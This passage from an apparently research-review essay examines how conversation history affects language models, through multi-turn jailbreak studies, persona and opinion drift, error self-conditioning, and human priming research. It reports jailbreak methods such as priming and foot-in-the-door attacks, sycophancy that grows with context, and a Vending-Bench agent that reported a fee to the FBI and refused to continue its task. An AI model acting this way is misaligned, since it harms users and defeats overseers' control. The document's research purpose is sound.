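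The scoring may have favored the flattened version too. The judge scored only the final reply in the original conversations, but a reply to the combined prompt covered every item, so it had more places for harmful content to appear. The conversations also followed fixed scripts, so the attacker couldn't adapt to a new model's replies. The most severe answers were sometimes rarer after flattening. In GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the original conversations produced an answer with the maximum harm score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% for the single prompts.

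Some tactics did depend on turns. Flattening the conversation into a single prompt weakened attempts to make the model continue from its own refusal, because the refusal was no longer there. However, it made distracting instructions more effective. Attacks therefore do not always need several turns, but the model's own replies may still matter in some conversations.

### Results from 2026 system cards

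OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, describes automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. The attackers differed considerably from those OpenAI had used in training, and the tests excluded the additional classifiers that protect the public service. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tests than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model is much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions.

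This is encouraging for safety, but it doesn't show how much a history moves the newer model. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attack within a given number of attempts. That standard is sensible for a product that persistent attackers will target, but the score combines the effect of the conversation with the effects of the attacker's adaptation and repeated attempts. A model could score better because it starts further from the threshold, even if the same history still shifts its log-odds by the same amount.

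Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports multi-turn behavior similar to that of Opus 4.8, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Performance on single requests and on whole conversations can evidently change separately between versions, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

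## Changes in long conversations without an attacker

In most long conversations with a language model, people are reading documents, fixing code or talking about their lives, not trying to get around the model's rules. Models drift in these conversations too. It is less clear whether they also become easier to tip into erratic behavior, because few researchers have tested the same cue after both short and long stretches of ordinary use.

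### Political opinions after long reading

In the experiments in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, researchers asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked the question again. They recorded the opinions it stated and, separately, the actions it chose in tasks where each option implied a political side.

In the tasks closest to ordinary use, the model either read up to 80,000 words on a political topic or researched one on the web. Half of the 14 topics leaned conservative and half progressive. The 51 questions were on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

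| Model | Opinions, reading | Opinions, research | Actions, reading | Actions, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Deliberate pressure often had a larger effect. When a second model argued with GPT-5 for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. When the other model tried to persuade it with facts, it changed 72.7%. Stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, while chosen actions kept changing as the conversation grew.

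The reading results are hard to interpret because some answers would probably have changed anyway, and the main comparison has no control in which the model answers twice with only neutral text in between. The conservative share of GPT-5's answers rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive texts. The net movement toward the text's politics averaged only about 4 points, although 13.5% of the answers changed. If both figures cover the same answers, about a third of the changes went against the text's politics.

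Longer reading generally increased the shift from conservative texts, but most of the shift from progressive texts came early. But long reading may not be necessary. In a follow-up with selected texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 77% of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences from conservative texts. It changed at least 83% when it read the full texts with up to 200 of the most relevant sentences blanked out. The researchers conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than particular facts.

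These measurements show only drift, because the final question was the same neutral one as before and didn't push the model toward a new answer. To test whether long reading also made the model easier to sway, the researchers could have added a weak argument for the opposite view and compared its effect after long and short readings.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model can also drift because of its own earlier replies. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

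Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so length can't explain the difference. The scoring can't explain it either, because a reply counted as correct if it added the latest number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Length did matter for smaller models, which lost accuracy even with an error-free history.

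This is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones, but the effect doesn't occur in every kind of model. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate after a history full of errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' training rewarded success at the task over continuing the existing text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns weakened the influence of those turns. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers.

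The experiment varied the background context in careful steps but had no cue that encouraged mistakes, so it shows drift. One way to add a cue would be to vary the difficulty of the last addition problem. This would show whether a bad history makes the model more sensitive to difficulty or just more error-prone at every level of difficulty.

*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about videos. Removing the earlier replies improved the accuracy of all six models tested, and wrong earlier replies biased later answers. Adding a recap in the final turn also raised accuracy, by 1.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The researchers attribute only part of the decline in accuracy to the earlier replies.

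### Removing the model's past replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues looked for the same problem in real chat logs. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer users' messages with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those from the full history. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly. The loss was small partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense by themselves.

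In some conversations, the model's earlier replies made its later ones worse. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for code that used a different method, t-SNE. The model wrote the t-SNE code correctly when the earlier reply was left out of its context, but with that reply included, it copied over a UMAP setting that caused a bug. Across 150 conversations, a second model found problems of this general kind in 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies, or about 14%.

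Huang and colleagues tested whether any text of the same length would have the same effect. For 96 of the flagged replies, they replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text and ran GPT-5.2 again. None of the new replies was flagged. This result is less decisive than it looks because the researchers reran only replies that had already gone wrong, and some would have improved by chance even with the original history. Replacing the history also removed any false claims or old code that the model could have carried over. A fairer control would also have rerun the flagged replies with their histories intact.

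The replies in these logs came mostly from other models, so "own words" here means words that the transcript attributes to the assistant. The results are still relevant to self-conditioning, because a model with fixed weights has no record of what it said earlier except the transcript. But they concern drift, and most of that drift consists of ordinary mistakes, such as a leftover setting in a program, rather than erratic behavior in the sense used here.

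### Do habits persist from one turn to the next?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether three behaviors repeat within a conversation: false answers, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear). They built conversations from existing sets of questions and recorded whether each reply showed the behavior. They then added two probabilities, the chance that a reply shows the behavior if the previous reply did and the chance that a reply doesn't show it if the previous reply didn't. If the previous reply made no difference, the sum would be 1.

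Averaged over three small open models, the sum was about 1.12 for false answers and 1.58 for refusals, with sycophancy in between. In one set of harmful requests, a refusal followed 90% of refusals but only 33% of other replies. This gap doesn't by itself show a strong habit, because the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other. Even a model with no access to its previous replies would tend to refuse two similar harmful requests in a row.

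When the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They take this to mean that habits need a coherent topic, but similarity between neighboring questions could explain much of the persistence. They ran a better test on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing replies to the same question after different previous replies. The previous reply raised the chance of the same behavior by about 3 percentage points for false answers, 5 and 17 points in two sets of refusal questions, and 13 and 20 points in two sets of sycophancy questions. For the harmful requests in the example, the effect in log-odds was about 0.75, compared with 2.9 in the original analysis, which averaged three models.

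The smaller effect is more relevant to the threshold because the question stayed the same. The results suggest that an earlier reply can move a model toward or away from refusing. However, the earlier questions could differ along with the reply, so the reply may not be the only cause. Each question also had only one version, so the test can't separate an additive shift from sensitization. The persistence of refusals favors safety, as it did when Li and colleagues inserted refusals into jailbreak conversations.

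Simhi and colleagues also averaged the models' activations at the start of replies that showed a behavior, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals but only 6 to 14 degrees for false answers. Across models and behaviors, wider angles went with more persistence (correlation 0.78). The researchers describe this as a "geometric trap" that holds the model in its current behavior. But the angles stayed about the same in the shuffled conversations, where the persistence was mostly gone, so a wide angle isn't enough to make a behavior persist.

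### Drifting away from the assistant

The Bing chatbot's declaration of love looked more like a change of character than a repeated mistake. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure such changes in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in its default role and in 275 others, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average for the other roles from the default average to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to adopt other identities, and a strong push often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

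The researchers then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models being tested stayed near the assistant end of the axis during coding and writing help. All three moved much farther away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. In the messages before the lowest readings, users typically disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked what its experience was like.

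This drift may owe more to the user's latest message than to the accumulated conversation. Its content predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Therapy conversations may therefore drift largely because their later messages are more emotional. Lu and colleagues point out that those messages also depend on the conversation before them, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation. Sending the same emotional message on turn 2 and on turn 15 would separate them.

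One of their experiments comes closer to testing a threshold. The researchers created 2,750 openings by combining the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions. After each opening, they asked 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The farther the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered the harmful questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. This goes beyond drift, because the model responded differently to the same harmful questions after different openings.

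Distance from the assistant didn't fully explain the harmful answers, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from it but the demon gave more of them. The context was one exchange long and the user had requested the role, so the experiment doesn't show that a long ordinary conversation has the same effect. Ranking the 440 questions by how often the model answers them in a fresh conversation could reveal more about the threshold, because the questions would then serve roughly as a cue of varying strength.

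Drift along this axis can also reverse without a reset. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who arranged insider trading. As the user moved on to practical questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, the activations returned to the normal assistant range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the runs.

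### Does drift keep growing?

*Drift No More?* argues that drift levels off. In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that conflicted with those rules. In the other, the tested models played the customers in simulated customer service conversations. The gap between each model's predictions and GPT-4.1's fluctuated but didn't keep growing. Reminders of the goal narrowed the gap by 6% to 12% in the customer service task.

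The researchers describe a restoring force that pulls the model back after it drifts. To look for one, they fitted the line

change in the gap = *a* + *b* × current gap

A negative *b* means that large gaps tend to shrink, but random variation alone can produce the same result. Suppose the gap on each turn is a fixed average *μ* plus independent noise. The next gap is then *μ* on average whatever the current one is, so the expected change is *μ* minus the current gap, which makes *a* equal to *μ* and *b* equal to −1. Without reminders, the fitted value of *b* was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B, both close to the −1 that noise alone would produce, and −1.43 for Llama 3.1 8B.

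This still counts against rapid accumulation, since a gap that built on itself would give a *b* closer to zero. But it isn't evidence of a force pulling the model back, and noise could easily hide a slow rise over so few turns. Salmani and Lewis's conversations kept getting less safe well after the sixth reply, but their user was deliberately persistent. The experiments in *Drift No More?* also had no cue, so a steady gap doesn't rule out a falling threshold.

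A model can also appear to drift because it has repeated chances to fail. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), Qwen 3 32B received a wrong suggestion on every turn and lost 40 to 60 percentage points of accuracy. Some of that loss would have occurred even if the model had been no more likely to give in on the last turn than on the first.

Agents can run for much longer than any of these conversations. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models that are now several generations old manage a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, with only the latest 30,000 tokens of history in context. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine before a delivery had arrived. When that failed, it declared the business closed, then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as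 a cybercrime. When later told to continue, it insisted that the business no longer existed.

Emailing the FBI about a late delivery is a large response to a small problem, so this run fits the definition of erratic behavior well. But it doesn't show that the earlier history had lowered the threshold, because nobody gave the same delivery problem to a fresh agent. Misread deliveries were the usual trigger across models, and every new order was another chance to misread one.

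Backlund and Petersson tested whether the breakdowns came from a full context. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the memory filled up and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167, but with so few data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75. The differences in timing are more persuasive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before its memory was full, so a full context was neither necessary for a breakdown nor enough to cause one immediately.

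That is evidence against length as the only cause, but self-conditioning remains possible because a context window of constant size can still fill up with the agent's own alarmed messages. Such a state isn't always permanent. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, spent hundreds of messages producing little of use, then noticed a delivery email and resumed sales. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) offers a way to detect such meltdowns from the pattern of an agent's tool calls but doesn't investigate their cause.

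### Reports from real use

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages over a long period. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so "degrade" must mean that the training has less influence on the replies.

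The hotline example describes more than drift, because a similar message gets a safe reply early on and an unsafe one later. OpenAI had access to far more conversations than outside researchers, so its admission deserves some weight. But the statement includes no failure rates for different conversation lengths and no comparison of the same message after a short and a long history, so it can't show how large the effect was or what caused it.

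OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further changes meant to help the chatbot notice risk that emerges gradually. These changes aim to give the conversation's history more influence on replies, because a message that would be harmless in a fresh conversation may call for a different reply after an hour of worrying ones.

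Over about 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks came to believe, falsely, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analyzed the transcripts. Such an analysis can show how often the chatbot agreed with Brooks, but not whether the accumulated conversation made the model more agreeable. Testing that would require sending Brooks's later messages to the same model without the preceding weeks of conversation.

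Lu and colleagues staged a smaller version of this kind of conversation with Qwen 3 32B. The user grew more certain that they had discovered something about AI consciousness and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting how far the model's activations could move from the assistant end, Qwen's replies were more measured. So the user's messages alone didn't make the original replies inevitable, although this was only one conversation.

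*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at MIT, provides the best controlled evidence from real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 US students asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they normally would. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without these histories, and measured how often the models avoided telling users they were in the wrong.

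The result depended on the model and the form of the history. A memory profile, which condenses what a chatbot has learned about a user, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. These increases were larger than those from the full conversations. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversations increased agreement by 25%, and the profiles made no significant difference. Neither form significantly changed agreement for GPT-5.1.

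In those three models, a short profile had a larger effect than the full conversation, so information about the user seems to matter more than length. But artificial conversations unrelated to the user also increased Llama 4 Scout's agreement, by 15%, so much of the effect in that model may come from having any earlier conversation at all.

The requests for advice were the same with and without the history, so the study shows that ordinary conversations can change how a model responds to a fixed message. It doesn't show whether the threshold moved or the models just became more agreeable about everything. Jain and colleagues could test this by varying how clearly the user is in the wrong. If history lowers the threshold, a weaker excuse should be enough for the model to approve of what the user did.

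The study also measured whether explanations of political topics came to reflect the user's own views. A conversation history made a difference only when the model could infer those views from it. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. In those cases, the history raised students' ratings of how well the explanations matched their views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

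## Priming in people, and whether language models show it

People often say that the earlier turns of a long conversation "primed" a model for a strange reply. In psychology, priming is the effect of an earlier stimulus on the response to a later one. The term covers several effects that have different causes and last anywhere from a fraction of a second to days, and some of the most famous ones have failed to replicate. Whether the comparison with people helps depends on which effect it refers to.

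### How one word helps with the next

David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt ran the classic experiment in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (1971). Twelve high school students saw two strings of letters at once and pressed a key to say whether both were English words. They took 940 milliseconds on average for unrelated pairs such as "bread" and "doctor", but 855 for related pairs such as "bread" and "butter". They also made fewer errors on the related pairs (6.3% against 8.7%), so they weren't faster just because they were careless. In a second experiment, with a slightly different task, the gap was 117 milliseconds. Other researchers have replicated this effect, called semantic priming, many times.

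John Morton, who plotted the parallel curves for *raspberries*, had already proposed a mechanism in *Interaction of Information in Word Recognition* (1969), in which every word a person knows has a counter called a logogen. Print and context both add to the count, and the person recognizes the word when the count reaches a threshold. If "butter" needs 10 units and "bread" has supplied 3, the print has to supply only 7. This is an additive shift in the terms used here, because each unit of print still counts as much as before. The extra count fades in about a second. Recognizing a word also lowers that word's threshold for much longer. Morton used this to explain why repeated words stay easier to recognize.

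Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus described memory as a network of linked concepts in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing* (1975). Reading "bread" activates that concept, and the activation spreads along the links to "butter", making it faster to recognize. The activation weakens with distance and fades over time or when the person turns to something else. James Neely (1977) showed how quickly this priming occurs by telling people to expect part of a building after the word "body". When the next word came 250 milliseconds later, people were still faster at recognizing a part of the body, such as "heart". With a delay of 700 milliseconds or more, they were slower at it, because by then they were expecting part of a building.

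Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon argued in *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory* (1988) that nothing has to spread in advance. In their account, people combine the two words into a compound cue and respond faster if the combination is familiar. One version of the theory calculates familiarity by adding up, over all stored memories,

(strength of first word's link)ʷ × (strength of second word's link)¹⁻ʷ

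where *w* is the weight on the first word. Suppose there are only two memories and *w* is 0.5. If "bread" and "butter" both have a link of strength 1 to the same memory and 0.2 to the other, their familiarity is 1.2. If "bread" and "doctor" have their strong links to different memories, it is only 0.89. The effect lasts as long as the first word stays in short-term memory, so a few other words can end it.

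Priming also affects grammar. Someone who has just heard "the woman gave the book to the man" is more likely to say "sent the letter to the boy" than "sent the boy the letter". Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock explained this structural priming as learning in *Becoming Syntactic* (2006). Their neural network predicts each next word and adjusts its weights slightly when the prediction is wrong. It never stops learning, so every sentence changes the weights, and a surprising structure changes them more. These changes should last, and Bock and Zenzi Griffin (2000) found that structural priming in people could survive ten unrelated sentences. Other studies cited in *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) found that priming tends to decay with intervening material and grow with repeated exposure.

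The effects of spreading activation and compound cues end within seconds, so both would be poor explanations if a person became easier to tip into erratic behavior after an hour of talk. The effects of error-driven learning could last an hour, but in Chang and colleagues' network that learning changes the weights, and an ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't change the model's weights.

### Social priming and small favors

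Social priming is the much bolder idea that incidental words can change what people do afterward. In *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows had students unscramble sentences, some of which contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". Students who had read those words took about 8.3 seconds to walk down a corridor, while the others took 7.3.

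Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with 120 people and timed them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. They found no difference. In a second experiment, they led some of the experimenters to expect slow walking, and only those experimenters' participants slowed down. In 2018, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues failed to replicate another famous study, which had reported that thinking about professors improved people's trivia scores. Across 23 laboratories, the average effect was close to zero.

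In the foot-in-the-door effect, people who have granted a small request become more likely to grant a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked homemakers in California to let a team of men spend two hours cataloging their household products. Of those who received only this request, 22% agreed. Of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 53% agreed, so the effect lasted for days and amounted to a shift of about 1.4 in log-odds. A call that only introduced the organization raised the rate to just 28%, so earlier contact alone was not enough. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favor start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps. The effect has held up better than social priming, but a 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that it was small on average.

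Papers on jailbreaks often borrow from this literature. *Response Attack* (Ziqi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "contextual priming" as earlier stimuli covertly biasing later judgments, and reports that a mildly harmful earlier reply makes a model more likely to give a more harmful one. The 2025 version of *Response Attack* and *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses* (2025), another paper on priming attacks, both cite the walking study. One attack in *MT-JailBench* is named after the foot-in-the-door effect.

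In *MEEA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) draw on the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. They propose that a series of low-risk questions gradually lowers a model's "alertness threshold". The human effect is well established, but it concerns liking for a repeated stimulus, which is quite unlike reduced caution about a series of different questions. The paper's main comparison, with seven other attacks, shows which attack succeeds most often, but it doesn't measure a threshold because the attacks differ in their final messages as well as in what comes before them.

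The measurements on models don't depend on the human priming studies, so a bad citation to those studies doesn't make the measurements wrong. But the human studies add no support either. Evidence that a model gives worse answers after a bad reply has to come from experiments on models.

### Meaning and grammar in language models

Language models don't have reaction times in the human sense, so researchers look for priming in their probabilities, their internal representations or the text they produce. In *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) tested GPT-3, an older model, with word pairs from experiments on people. As in people, activation was higher for "lime" and "lemon" than for "tourist" and "lemon". But similarity of meaning predicted activation better in GPT-3 than in people.

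Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested structural priming in text that models wrote themselves. They used seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, all of them base models, which have not had the further training that produces a chatbot. Each model read a sentence such as "a woman gave a toy to a man" and then completed a fragment such as "The student sent the". All seven models produced the structure they had just read more often than they did after no sentence, after a sentence with an unrelated structure, or after one with the competing structure.

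The effect was usually stronger when the second sentence reused a noun from the first. Pucci and colleagues attribute this to coherence between the sentences, but acknowledge that the repeated noun could also explain it. Their measurements are rough because another program sorted the completions. When people checked the output of one model, only half of the completions the program had labeled as the "to" structure had it. The program's errors probably affected all conditions, so they are more likely to distort the size of the priming effect than to create it.

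In people, rarer structures usually cause more priming. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports the same inverse frequency effect in language models. Pucci and colleagues found that the rare structure ("gave the man the book") increased more relative to its starting rate, but the common one ("gave the book to the man") increased by more percentage points.

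A constant shift in log-odds would produce both patterns. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 20% rate to 40%, doubling it, and a 5% rate to 12.5%, multiplying it by 2.5. So the rare structure isn't necessarily any better at priming.

### Do models learn from surprise?

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for the inverse frequency effect in language models to test whether they learn from context the way Chang and colleagues' network does. They found the effect and concluded that in-context learning can be regarded as a form of error-driven learning, even though the weights stay fixed.

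That is a reasonable interpretation, but a Bayesian learner would show the effect too. Suppose it has seen the common structure 8 times and the rare one twice, and estimates the probability of each as its share of the total. One more rare example raises the log-odds of the rare structure by 0.41, while one more common example raises the log-odds of the common structure by only 0.12. The learner gets this result by counting, without computing an error, so we can't use the inverse frequency effect to choose between the two accounts.

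The same researchers, Zhou, McCoy and Frank, then tried to reproduce priming by steering in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026). They ran Llama models on groups of sentences that shared a verb and a structure, and averaged the activations at the verb. They added the resulting vector to the activations for a new sentence that had no context. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from the middle and later layers moved the model toward the matching structure for all 22 verbs.

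However, the inverse frequency effect disappeared. Verbs that usually take the "to" structure gave a stronger push toward it, whereas error-driven learning predicts a weaker one. Zhou and colleagues found information about surprise in the vectors, and editing that information could change the model's preferences, but simply adding the vector left it unused. They liken the vectors to the temporary activation in older theories of priming, and suggest that the missing part may resemble the equivalent weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived.

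They extracted their vectors only at the verb, so another method might capture more. Still, the result adds to doubts about whether steering, which Bigelow and colleagues used to test their formula, can substitute for a cue in a conversation.

### Repetition and distance

Priming in people fades with time as well as distraction. A model with fixed weights responds the same way to a given transcript whether the user paused for a second or a week, so researchers vary the amount of text in between. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, did this with 15 models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights, most of them from 2024. Seven were base models and eight were instruct models, which are trained further to follow instructions. The models classified words as living or nonliving. Each test word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances.

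Ren and Wang measured the log-odds of the correct answer against the wrong one, which is the difference between their log-probabilities. By the fourth appearance, the log-odds had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in every base model, regardless of how many words separated the appearances. This increase is at least as large as the shift from an hour of intimate conversation in the worked example. The instruct models mostly improved less, and in five of them the benefit clearly shrank as the appearances got further apart. Repetition made the answers worse in two instruct models.

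Most of this effect came from the repeated answer, not the repeated word. The transcript contained the earlier answers, so a model could find "tiger" followed by "living" and give the same reply. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the improvement. The instruct models did worse on repeated words than on new ones. The improvement was more like looking up an answer than recognizing "butter" faster after "bread".

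Forty people did a version of the same task. Their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds at a word's first appearance to 539 at its fourth. The benefit shrank with distance, as it did in the instruct models, but never reversed. Responses sped up by 131 milliseconds for rare words and 87 for common ones, while the models showed no such difference.

A second experiment allows a rougher comparison of the size of the priming effect in models and people. Both completed vague sentences, such as one about a man who had to see a doctor about his ___, after encountering the target word ("rash") in other sentences. Three earlier exposures raised the target's log-probability by 2.1 to 4.1 in base models and 0.6 to 1.9 in instruct models. The share of people who produced the target rose from 11.2% to 41.7%, an increase of about 1.3 in log-probability. The effect in instruct models was therefore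 close to that in people, although the procedures differed.

Ren and Wang call base models "automatic" and instruct models "controlled", terms from a theory of human attention. The labels describe the pattern well but don't explain it. Ren and Wang acknowledge that the instruct models' further training may simply have taught them to avoid repetition. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger the instruct model, the less it gained from repetition. If that holds for today's much larger chatbots, findings about priming in base models could greatly overstate how easily a repeated word affects these chatbots.

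### Long contexts full of bad grammar

Most priming experiments use one or two earlier sentences. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) added sentences until the input reached about 1,000 tokens. They tested GPT-2 and five OPT models, all older base models, on pairs of sentences that differed in only a few words, one grammatical and one not. A model was correct if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They then put the same context before both sentences and measured how accuracy changed.

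Wikipedia text had no significant effect at any length. Grammatical sentences of the same type as the test pair raised accuracy by 15 percentage points or more at the longest lengths. Sentences with the same kind of error as the test pair lowered accuracy by 50 to 80 points, far below chance, so the models usually chose the ungrammatical sentence. Sentences with other kinds of errors lowered accuracy by 20 points at most. The effects grew as the context got longer, and errors affected the largest model most.

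For these models, length mattered only because a longer context held more relevant examples. When Sinha and colleagues made the context sentences look less like the test sentences by adding clauses and quotation marks, the effect shrank only slightly. The models were evidently responding to the type of grammar and not just copying a template. In Kim and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, by contrast, even dummy Latin text could change a model's behavior, possibly because those models had learned to refuse and irrelevant text can disrupt refusal without priming anything.

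The design is close to the ideal test of a threshold because the test pair stays the same while the context varies. The researchers reported accuracy, which shows that the models' preferences moved but not whether they moved by the same amount for every pair. The difference between a pair's two log-probabilities measures the model's preference. Comparing this difference before and after adding the context would show whether the context shifted every preference by the same amount or affected some pairs more than others.

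### The conditioning argument

In *Pavlov's Dog and Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare models to the dogs that Ivan Pavlov trained to salivate at a sound. They argue that a small amount of new or rare text influences a model more than a much larger amount of repetitive or neutral text, and call this "context conditioning". In their explanation, surprising text creates a large prediction error, and attention then gives that text extra weight. If they are right, a strange message after a long, uniform conversation could have an especially strong effect.

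They describe the process with an equation that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 for learning in animals:

Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(*λ* − Σ*V*ⱼ)

*V*ᵢ is how strongly the animal associates cue *i*, such as a bell, with an outcome, such as food. *α*ᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, *β* is the speed of learning, and *λ* is the strongest association the outcome can support. The sum covers all the cues present, so the part in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the animal expected.

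Suppose *λ* is 1 and *αβ* is 0.3. After one pairing of bell and food, the bell's strength is 0.3. After two it is 0.51, and after three 0.66. Each pairing adds less because the food is less of a surprise. If the trainer adds a light once the bell has reached 0.9, the next pairing adds only 0.03 (0.3 × 0.1) to the light's strength, because the bell already predicts the food. Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in rats in the late 1960s.

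Blocking is a problem for the conditioning argument because this equation measures how surprising the outcome is, not the cue. The animal learns almost nothing about the light, even though the light is completely new. Zhang and colleagues get around this by giving rare text a high *α*, but in the original model *α* is a fixed property of the cue, such as the loudness of a bell. Later theories by Nicholas Mackintosh (1975) and by John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall (1980) would suit the argument better because they let attention to a cue change with experience.

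It is also unclear what *λ* stands for in a language model. For an animal, *λ* depends on the outcome, such as food, and the animal's expectation is the sum of the *V*s. Zhang and colleagues instead use *λ* for the language model's expectation about the next token. A prompt usually contains nothing that corresponds to food, because no reward or punishment follows the text.

The equation describes learning over many trials, while a model processes its context with fixed weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the framework a conceptual analogy and noting that a full computational model doesn't exist yet. I don't think this objection rules out the analogy, since fixed weights can still produce behavior that resembles learning.

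A test for blocking would be more informative. The experimenter could show a model examples in which one feature predicts the answer, then examples in which a second feature always accompanies the first, and then test the second feature alone. If the equation applies, the second feature should have much less influence than if the two features had appeared together from the start. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

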